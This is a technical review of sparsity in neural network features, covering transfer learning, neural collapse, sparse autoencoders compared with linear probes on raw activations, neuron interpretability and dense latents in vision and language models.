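A more direct test would start from the network trained with softmax cross-entropy, set the weakest pooled values of each image to zero and train probes on the rest. Djurisic and colleagues did something similar for ImageNet itself and lost almost no accuracy after discarding 65% of the values. Transfer accuracy could still drop, because the weak values might contain details that help distinguish car models but aren't needed for ImageNet's classes. If the probes did as well on the remaining values as on the full set, sparsity itself would not harm transfer.

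### Fine-tuning removes most of the difference

The choice of objective mattered much less when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new dataset. Average accuracy was 86.2% for networks first trained with softmax cross-entropy, 85.6% with squared error, 85.2% with logit normalisation and 85.1% with cosine softmax. On cars, where the probes had differed by 45 points, all four accuracies were between 91.2% and 91.4%.

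This is probably because the objectives changed only the end of the network. Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer, measuring how similarly two layers represent the same images. The layers were much alike until about the 13th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, and activation density was also similar in the first three of the four stages. Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, so it can rebuild what the objective had removed.

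Some gaps remained after fine-tuning. On the 397 kinds of scene, networks first trained with softmax cross-entropy reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for logit normalisation and 56.9% for cosine softmax. Still, an engineer who plans to fine-tune has little reason to choose a network by how dense its last layer is.

### Neural collapse and new classes

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues observed that when a classifier keeps training after it has fitted its training images, the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards the class average, and the averages move as far apart as they can. They called this neural collapse, and it is the limiting case of class separation. If a network collapsed completely, all photographs of one class would have the same last-layer activations, so a probe trained on those activations couldn't tell the photographs apart.

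Theorists have nevertheless argued that collapse helps transfer. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure it for two classes as

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class averages).

V is small when classes are tight and well separated. Galanti and colleagues proved that if V is small for the training classes, it should also be small for new classes, provided that the training and new classes come from the same distribution and the network was trained on enough classes and enough images of each. A few labelled examples are then enough to learn a new class, because their average is close to the true class average.

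They also bounded the error of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average. With k classes and n examples of each, the error is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). Suppose five classes each have a variance of 1 and their averages are all 10 apart, so V = 0.01. With five examples of each class, the bound is 77%, hardly better than the 80% error of guessing. If the activations of each class also form a spherical cloud in 500 dimensions, a tighter version of the bound gives 13%. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) similarly notes that the theoretical bound on transfer error can be very large even when the actual error is small.

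Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested the frozen features on groups of five unseen classes from the same dataset. Networks trained on more classes did better on the unseen classes and had lower V on them. But their V on the training classes tended to be higher, because the training task was harder. Ranking the networks by how far their training classes had collapsed would therefore have given the wrong order for transfer.

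The theory can be partly reconciled with the results on car models, because it is about new classes that resemble a random draw from the old ones. Telling apart the 196 car models instead requires finer distinctions than ImageNet does, so a network that treats similar cars alike does well on ImageNet and badly on the new task. Few-shot experiments have also given mixed results. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which greater class separation improved accuracy on new classes and another in which the more accurate networks separated the classes less.

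Other evidence is less favourable to collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) compared networks saved at different points in training and found that those that had collapsed more on their training data transferred worse to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) surveys work that also links more diverse last-layer features to better transfer, and that describes a trade-off between accuracy on the original task and accuracy after transfer.

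Collapse is about how closely activations cluster around their class averages, so these results are only weak evidence about firing rates. A class average can have many non-zero entries or few, as in the invented layers for cars and dogs. Findings about collapse are relevant to sparsity only if the two occur together, as they did in the networks with under 25% non-zero values.

### Features that few tasks use

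The best argument that sparsity helps transfer is about how few features each task uses, rather than how rarely each feature fires. For example, a feature for the overall brightness of a photograph fires on every image, but most tasks can ignore it. A feature for fur fires on a minority of images but helps with dozens of tasks about animals.

Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, trained networks to have sparse features, meaning that each task uses only a few of them. All tasks share one network, and each has its own linear classifier on top. Training penalizes the classifiers' weights in two ways. The first penalty is the sum of their absolute values, which pushes each task to rely on few features. The second is the entropy of how the total weight is spread over the features, which is low when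 different tasks rely on the same ones. Neither penalty acts on the activations, so a feature can fire on every image and still count as sparse in this sense.

Fumero and colleagues first used artificial images of simple shapes with known properties, such as size and position. One task was to decide whether there was a big object on the left. They scored, out of 100, how well single features matched single properties. The score was 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with only the sparsity penalty, and 98.8 with both the sparsity and sharing penalties. With the sparsity penalty alone, the network tended to split one property over several features or duplicate it. Too strong a sharing penalty squeezed the features into too few groups.

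On real images, they tested whether the features still work when the images change but the classes stay the same. The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Waterbirds shows land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water, and a network can mistakenly learn the background instead of the bird. The table compares ordinary training with the penalised version when the final classifier gets one or ten labelled examples per class.

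| Dataset | Ordinary, 1 example | Penalised, 1 example | Ordinary, 10 examples | Penalised, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.5% | 81.5% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| VLCS | 59.7% | 68.2% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| OfficeHome | 56.4% | 58.4% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Waterbirds | 79.8% | 88.4% | 84.2% | 89.2% |

The penalised features did better in every comparison. Both networks used the same type of final classifier, so the gain came from the features. In a separate test on Waterbirds, accuracy improved most for land birds on water, from 52% to 73%. This fits the idea that the penalties make it easier for a classifier to leave out a misleading feature such as the background.

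Both penalties were active in the experiment, so it can't show how much of the gain is due to sparsity. Fumero and colleagues report that an earlier method based on sparsity alone does not carry over well to real data. They also prove that the two conditions together can recover the true properties behind the images, but only with unlimited data and under assumptions that they acknowledge real images probably violate.

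Their tests also differ from the one on car models because the new images belonged to familiar classes. A network could pass all of them without features for distinctions it had never needed.

Sparse features learned without labels carry a similar risk. Wen and Li's contrastive network had far fewer colour features than one trained with labels, so it would be at a disadvantage on a task that depends on colour. Kornblith and colleagues also note that the settings with the highest accuracy on the contrastive task don't give the best features for linear classifiers.

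### Can activation sparsity predict the success of fine-tuning?

If sparse activations reliably indicated transferable features, engineers could use them to predict how well a network will do on a new task. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes activation sparsity in a tool that predicts the result of fine-tuning a language model before the full run. The tool combines 24 measurements, of which 14 describe the new training data and 10 come from a trial run of 100 training steps. Activation sparsity, one of those 10, is the share of values in a hidden layer that are close to zero, averaged over the trial run.

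Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different data and settings, and scored each result on a test of general knowledge. They predicted the scores of 370 held-out runs from measurements of the data and measurements from a trial run. The root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points with both kinds of measurements, 3.50 with only those of the data, and 3.38 with only those from the trial run.

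Activation sparsity seems to have contributed little to the prediction. The strongest predictors were how steady the loss was during the trial run and how little it rose after small random changes to the weights. Next came two signs of poor data, unusual examples and near-duplicates. Luo and colleagues give no separate figure for activation sparsity. They started with over 50 candidate measurements and kept discarding the weakest until removing another would have raised the error by more than about 0.01 points, so its presence among the final 24 implies only a small contribution.

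They regard moderate sparsity as healthy and high sparsity as a sign that the data use too little of the model, for instance because the examples are narrow or all follow one template. The main runs all started from the same model, so differences in sparsity between them reflected the data and settings. These runs therefore can't show whether a model whose features fire rarely is a better starting point than one whose features fire often.

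### Networks with few weights

Some studies of "sparse transfer" are about sparse weights. Iofinova, Peste and colleagues (*How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?*, 2021) reused ResNet-50 networks with 80% or 90% of their weights set to zero on 12 datasets. With a new linear classifier on frozen features, the best network with 90% zeros reached 60.5% accuracy on cars, compared with 53.4% for the network with all its weights. This doesn't contradict the results for sparse activations, because the experiments compared only weight sparsity.

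Some of the pruned networks had been trained with label smoothing, which moves a small part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Label smoothing is one of the eight alternative training objectives that Kornblith and colleagues tested. Iofinova and colleagues retrained these networks without it, and the new versions transferred better, especially with frozen features.

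## Do sparse autoencoder features serve downstream tasks better than raw activations?

Researchers can also make features sparse after a network is trained. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, without changing the original network. Researchers use SAEs to try to undo superposition, in which several rare features share units. If this succeeds, each dictionary entry, or latent, stands for one property of the input, and a classifier for a new task should need only a few latents.

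### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes a layer's activations for one input, written as a list x, and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

Each latent in z is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. There are usually many more latents than activations. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = Dz + c.

Each column of D is the pattern of activations that one latent stands for, and the columns together form the dictionary.

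Suppose a layer has two activations, which can be negative, and stores three rare features as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An image with only the second feature, at strength 2, gives (−1, 1.73), so both activations are non-zero. An encoder with the same three patterns as its weights computes the sums −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder multiplies the second pattern by 2 and recovers the original activations. The autoencoder therefore represents the image with one non-zero latent out of three, while the layer used both of its activations.

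Training looks for the weights that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z|.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is an L1 penalty on the latents. The objective closely resembles Olshausen and Field's, but the encoder computes the latents in a single calculation instead of searching for them separately for each input.

The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. If an input contains one pattern of length 1 at strength s, the loss for a nonnegative latent value z is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes zero. Coates and Ng used this function, called a soft threshold, as an encoder.

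Top-k autoencoders avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Instead, they keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. Gated autoencoders keep a penalty but compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

L0 is the number of non-zero latents on an input, and population density is L0 divided by the dictionary size. An autoencoder with about 131,000 latents and an average L0 of 114 has a density of 0.09%. Its average latent also fires on 0.09% of inputs, because averaging on/off firing over latents and then over inputs gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order.

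That figure reflects a choice by the person who trained the autoencoder. A top-k autoencoder with k = 32 keeps 32 latents for a photograph, random noise or the activations of an untrained network. Evidence about the network therefore has to come from how well the latents reconstruct the activations, what they respond to and whether they help with a task, rather than from their sparsity alone.

### A badly chosen L0 can produce the wrong features

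Suppose a third of the photographs show no animal, a third show a furry animal without stripes, and a third show a furry animal with stripes. The layer stores fur as (1, 0) and stripes as (0, 1), so its activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). An autoencoder with two latents should learn one for fur and one for stripes.

If the autoencoder may use only one latent per photograph, it can't rebuild (1, 1) from separate patterns for fur and stripes. With the constants b and c at zero, it can rebuild everything perfectly by learning the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead. The second latent then means "fur with stripes", and the first doesn't fire on striped animals even though they have fur. Fur appears in two thirds of the photographs, but the latent that looks like a fur detector fires on one third.

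Allowing two latents makes the right answer possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. An L1 penalty even favours the wrong dictionary. If every pattern has length 1, the L1 penalty for a striped animal is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents and only √2 ≈ 1.41 with the combined latent.

Researchers call this problem feature absorption. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed it among the flaws that keep autoencoders from finding a network's true concepts. Absorption can also make a latent's firing rate differ a lot from how often its apparent concept occurs.

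Probing experiments suggest that a low L0 makes sparse autoencoders less useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on many autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 9B. The probes did better with a larger L0, while the number of latents in the dictionary hardly affected their performance.

### Probing vision models

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared latents with raw activations on image classification. They used three frozen networks: DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained autoencoders on the last layer's activations for ImageNet photographs, then trained one linear classifier on the raw activations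 and another on the latents.

They tested the classifiers on ImageNet and on four datasets with classes from ImageNet but different pictures: newly collected photographs, pencil sketches, photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The table shows accuracy for autoencoders with eight times as many latents as activations.

| Features | ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Hard photos | Art |
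|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, raw | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2, latents | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CLIP, raw | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, latents | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet, raw | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet, latents | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that autoencoders improve generalisation to new kinds of images, but the table only partly supports this. The latents did better in seven of the 15 comparisons and worse in eight. Averaged over the four altered datasets, they scored lower for every network: 66.7% against 67.6% for DINOv2, 55.4% against 55.8% for CLIP, and 29.4% against 32.4% for the ResNet. DINOv2's latents scored higher on three of those datasets, but they lost almost nine points on art, which outweighed the gains.

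The ResNet, the only ordinary convolutional network in the comparison, lost accuracy everywhere. Olson and colleagues attribute this to its training on ImageNet alone, which left it with features that don't generalise. They also acknowledge that more tuning might have raised the raw activations' scores.

Where latents did help, sparsity seems to have contributed. Autoencoders trained without a sparsity penalty (λ = 0) gave about the same accuracy as the raw activations, so the larger number of inputs to the classifier can't explain the gain. But CLIP's accuracy fell when the penalty was high.

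The latents were clearly better at matching groups of classes that people have names for. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy in which, for example, corgis are dogs. For each latent, Olson and colleagues found the smallest category that contains all the classes it fires on, and calculated the share of that category's classes it covers. Across DINOv2's 40 layers, only 479 of 491,520 latents, about one in a thousand, covered more than 99% of their category, but just 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original activations did. In one late layer, such latents matched whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

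### Steering a classifier without labels

Researchers can also use latents to steer a network, which means changing its activations while it runs. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP during zero-shot classification, where CLIP picks the class whose name best matches the image, without training on the new classes. They trained a top-k autoencoder on unlabelled images from the target dataset. For each test image, they multiplied its active latents by a constant, decoded the change, and added it to CLIP's activations.

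Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.1 points in all six combinations of two CLIP models and three main datasets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, where one model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 68.1%.

It's less clear that the sparse features deserve the credit. Chatzoudis and colleagues show that, before a final rescaling, their steered activations equal

x + α(x − c) + αε,

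where α sets the strength of the steering, c is close to the average activation over the training images, and ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the autoencoder rebuilt the activations perfectly, ε would be zero and the dictionary would drop out of the formula. What remains is a method that exaggerates how an image differs from the average image. Suppose the average is (3, 0) and an image gives (3, 1). With α = 1 the steered activations are (3, 2), and the angle between image and average grows from 18 to 34 degrees. An engineer could do that much by subtracting an average, with no autoencoder at all.

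Replacing CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of adding a correction to them, usually lowered accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the smaller CLIP model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%, depending on the version of the reconstruction, so the autoencoder had discarded much of the information the classifier needed.

Chatzoudis and colleagues then tested how much choosing better latents could raise accuracy. They retrieved similar labelled images and amplified the latents that distinguished images of the same class from the others. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 21.4 points, to 85.4%. They infer that useful sparse features exist but that the features most important for reconstruction are often not the ones a task needs. But most of the gain probably came from the labelled images. A baseline that used the same images but apparently steered CLIP's own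 activations reached 84.1% on CIFAR-100 and beat the latents on Tiny ImageNet with both CLIP models.

### Aircraft parts

A latent may identify something relevant in an image without the network depending on that latent. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the 768-channel activations at each of the 7×7 positions in the network's last feature maps, then picked eight latents with a recognisable theme, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

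For each latent, Sharma took the 50 positions in the test images where it fired most strongly. Blurring the matching part of the photograph and its immediate surroundings changed the network's prediction in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for blurring a random region of the same size. Setting the latent to zero at all 49 positions in an image never changed the prediction. It lowered the network's score for the correct class by 0.098 on average, compared with 4.5 for blurring.

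Blurring a region also removes patterns that other latents represent, so the two interventions differ greatly in size. Random regions may also contain more sky than the chosen ones, in which case some of the difference would only show that the latents fire on aircraft. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for a class is spread over many latents and positions, which fits the redundancy that makes deleting single units uninformative. Eight hand-picked latents can't represent the whole dictionary, and even among these, the landing-gear latents also fired on parts of the engine or lower fuselage.

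### Latents against linear probes in language models

The most careful comparisons with raw activations come from language models. A linear probe on raw activations should be hard to beat, because a sparse autoencoder computes its latents from those activations and can't add information. Latents can only make information easier to find, which should help most when training data are scarce or flawed.

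Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They fed each text to Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). For the latent-based probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. For the baselines, they applied five methods to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

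Comparing the best of many autoencoders with one baseline would favor the autoencoders, so the researchers imagined an engineer who tries every available method and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. They measured the chosen method's test performance with and without latent-based probes among the options. The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

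With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the engineer would have chosen a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding a method can lower performance when it wins on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, and flipping up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave the latents an average advantage.

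Latents also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example after translation into another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. A suspected cause was that the probes relied on latents that matched the task only by accident. Removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant raised the AUC on two of three such tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that their early results repeatedly favoured autoencoders until they found a stronger baseline.

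Smith and colleagues found a similar result when detecting users who ask a chatbot for harmful help. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources with new jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect on both sets. A single latent couldn't fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those 20 also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the prompts with new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

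One control tested whether the latents failed only because 20 were too few. A linear probe that could use every dimension of the autoencoder's reconstruction, which has as many dimensions as the original activations, also did significantly worse on the altered prompts. So the autoencoder had lost part of the signal, as it had in CLIP. Its objective rewards reconstructing whatever is large in the activations, but a small component can matter for a task.

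The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority but keep autoencoders as a tool. Its own probing experiment tested one concept, harmful intent, in one family of models, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But similar results from other groups on probing, steering and removing knowledge influenced the decision more than this experiment did.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

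Defenders of autoencoders can reply that these tests overlook what autoencoders are for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and may find others. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) use autoencoders for this reason in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They followed latents through the layers and training epochs of a vision transformer, and found that features often moved to a different layer early in training, more often towards the input than towards the output.

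Smith and colleagues found such a use in their own project, where the latents helped them notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end. A probe could have relied on these differences instead of the content. They removed the differences before the comparison and note that this may have helped the linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to detect faulty datasets and misleading correlations, but then got similar results with simpler methods.

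The reply defends autoencoders as tools for exploration but drops the claim that their latents are better classifier inputs. The reliability of individual latents matters more in exploration, because a researcher looking for unknown concepts has no labels to check them against. Järve and colleagues treat latents only as candidate features, because latents can change between training runs, split one property into several, or mix different properties.

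### Are the raw units already readable?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own units are mostly easy to interpret. If so, there is less need for a second model to translate them. Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate "poles", and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

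The percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata regards the weak activations as extensions of the same job, but a stricter judge could count several jobs. A higher cut-off makes the neuron both sparser and easier to describe, as does a higher cut-off for "firing" in networks without exact zeros.

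Cammarata makes a similar argument about InceptionV1, an older convolutional network in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A single neuron covered cars in general when the layer had fewer neurons, but separate neurons covered particular kinds of car when it had more. Adding neurons to a layer can thus make each one more specific, without any autoencoder.

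Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured more directly how much weak activations matter. They studied a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its highest 3% and lowest 3% of activations. Djurisic and colleagues got a similar result when they discarded the weakest pooled values in ResNet-50.

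How sparse a language model appears depends on whether one counts the share or the number of neurons it needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Someone who wants to read every neuron behind one prediction would therefore have about 20 times as many to read in the largest model.

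Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, questioned whether a neuron's firing is the right thing to look at. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the answer to the second question and part of the answer to the first, John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

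This weakens one argument for autoencoders, which rests largely on the fact that some neurons fire for unrelated inputs. It also means a neuron's lifetime density can change with the collection of texts while its effect on the output stays the same.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features of transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, closely correspond to individual neurons. The features that change between training runs are mostly among the rest. But the paper also cites standard tests in which learned features scored as more interpretable than neurons, with transcoder features scoring higher still, so it isn't settled whether learned features are better than neurons.

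Another option is to build sparsity into the network itself. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model whose MLP blocks keep only their k strongest activations throughout training, and finds that most neurons then respond to a single recognisable concept. The model uses these sparse activations to make its predictions, whereas a network studied with an autoencoder does not use the autoencoder's latents to make its own.

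Interpretable neurons are still not the best input for a known task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

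## What do features that fire on most inputs contribute?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to get latents that fire rarely, but some latents fire on a large share of inputs. One view is that these dense latents are by-products of training or background, and should be filtered out. Wen and Li's model of images, in which everything dense is noise, fits this view. The other view is that a network computes some things for every input, and that a method built to find rare features describes them badly.

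### Dense latents in language models

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly studied autoencoders with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In the last layer, about 100 latents were dense. These are only 0.6% of the latents, but on average at least ten of them fire on each token.

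Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite patterns, as one would expect because a latent can't be negative. Suppose a layer stores how far a token is from the middle of its sentence as a number between −1 and 1 along one direction. One latent can rebuild only the positive half, so the autoencoder needs another with the opposite pattern for the negative half. If the number is positive for half of the tokens, each latent fires on at most 50% of tokens, although the layer stores the number for every token.

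To measure the pairing, the researchers compared each latent with every other one, multiplying the cosine between their encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder patterns. Each latent's score was its highest product. Two exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Identical latents would also score 1, but high scores occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

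The researchers then tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They set the last layer's activations to zero along the directions spanned by its dense latents, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that weren't dense. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, while the control learned many. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

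So the density comes from the activations, not from a quirk of the autoencoder's training. But the test doesn't show that the language model uses these directions. It also doesn't distinguish a single dense signal from a blend of many rare ones. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such blends.

### What dense latents track

The researchers sorted the dense latents into six kinds. The table shows what each kind seems to track and the main evidence for it.

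| Kind | What it tracks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's topics is under discussion | Steering |
| Nullspace | Uncertainty about the next token | Ablation |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | Decoder weights |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Correlation |
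| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Direction of the weights |

Only the evidence for context-binding and nullspace latents came from changing the model as it ran. The position latents are plausible, since a model has to track roughly how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop. The paragraph latents also didn't respond to artificially inserted line breaks. But a correlation with position doesn't show that the model uses the position latents' directions to track its position.

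Context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, and the topic they fire on changes from text to text. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers had the model continue texts while pushing its activations towards one latent or the other. Another language model then judged whether each continuation was more like the earlier passages where one latent fired or those where the other did. For two of the better pairs, 77% and 82% of the changes in the judge's verdict were in the intended direction.

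When the judge instead compared continuations with passages from other texts that had activated the same latents, the share of unclear verdicts for the 11 best pairs rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. This suggests that the latents mark whatever topic is current in a text, although they could also stand for something general that is hard to describe, and in either case no single word describes them.

The nullspace latents lie along directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts. They can still affect how confident it is, because the model rescales its final activations to a fixed length before computing its predictions. Suppose the final activations are (2, 0), which become (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. If the two possible tokens score 2 and −2 times the first rescaled number, the model gives the favoured token a probability of 98%. Adding 2 to the second number gives (2, 2), which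 rescales to (0.71, 0.71), and the probability drops to 94%.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations along each of these directions with a constant. For some latents, this changed the uncertainty of the predictions much more than it did for randomly chosen latents, and one had an especially large effect. The effect shrank when the researchers held the rescaling factor fixed, as expected from the example. Other latents of this kind had almost no effect.

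The six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents. The intervention results show that some dense latents contribute to the model's computation, but they don't justify keeping every dense latent.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found a dense pattern that helps image classification. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries on the last layer of DINOv2, allowing an average of eight active entries per token. Their version of DINOv2 splits an image into 256 patch tokens and adds a class token, which summarises the image, and four register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch.

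They then measured how much a linear probe for each task relied on each entry. If A holds the activations, Z the latents, D the dictionary and W the probe's weights, then A ≈ ZD, so the probe's output is

AWᵀ ≈ Z(DWᵀ).

An entry's importance for a class is its average activation multiplied by the matching number in DWᵀ, which is the change in the class score per unit of activation. For example, an entry that has an average activation of 0.05 and raises the "rabbit" score by 2 per unit has an importance of 0.1 for "rabbit".

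This measure favours dense entries. An entry with an activation of 0.5 on every token of every image, and an effect of 0.4 per unit, has an importance of 0.2. That is twice as much, but the entry adds the same amount to every image's score, so it can't help tell rabbits from foxes. A high importance therefore needs support from other evidence.

Different tasks relied on different entries. The 50 most important entries for segmentation, which assigns each pixel to an object, all fired along outlines. Those for estimating depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture. Classification used a wider range of entries, and for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. This entry fires on much of the image but not on the animal, and stops firing if the animal is removed.

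To check what these entries depend on, the researchers hid random parts of each image and recorded how the entry's activation changed, using 8,000 runs per explanation. The activation depended most on the animal, even though the entry fired on the background. Looking only at where the entry fired would wrongly suggest that the network relied on the background.

The next table compares an idealised Elsewhere feature with a rabbit detector and a feature that means "not rabbit", assuming a rabbit covers 20 of a photo's 256 patches. The last two columns give the share of patches on which each feature fires, first in a collection where one photo in 1,000 shows a rabbit, then in a collection of only rabbit photos.

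| Feature | On the rabbit | Rest of the rabbit photo | Photo without a rabbit | Density, mixed photos | Density, rabbit photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit detector | Fires | Silent | Silent | 0.01% | 8% |
| Elsewhere | Silent | Fires | Silent | 0.09% | 92% |
| "Not rabbit" | Silent | Fires | Fires | 99.99% | 92% |

In a rabbit photo, the 20 patches where the Elsewhere feature doesn't fire are exactly the patches that show the rabbit. The feature also doesn't fire anywhere in photos without rabbits, so its inactive patches locate a rabbit only if it fires on other patches in the same photo. By contrast, the VGG-16 features that mark a class by their absence are low throughout an image.

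With densities computed on rabbit photos, a filter that drops every feature firing on more than 10% of patches would keep the rabbit detector and drop the Elsewhere feature. On the mixed collection, it would keep both. But if the same Elsewhere feature served 200 of 1,000 equally common classes, its density on the mixed collection would be about 18%, and the filter would drop it there too. So Elsewhere features are dense within an image but not necessarily across a dataset.

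Firing on the background also has an advantage for the classifier, which relies partly on an average over all patches. If all activations have strength 1 and a bush hides half of the rabbit, the detector's average falls from 0.08 to 0.04, while the Elsewhere feature's average stays above 0.9. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence over the image makes classification more robust when objects are partly hidden, but their masking test doesn't measure that.

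A separate experiment on DINOv2 suggests that objects also influence distant background. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) measured how sensitive background tokens are to their context. In the middle of the network, tokens near an object were more sensitive than those further away, but by the last layer the more distant tokens were slightly more sensitive. This fits a signal that reaches the whole background, although the experiment measured background tokens in general, not Elsewhere features.

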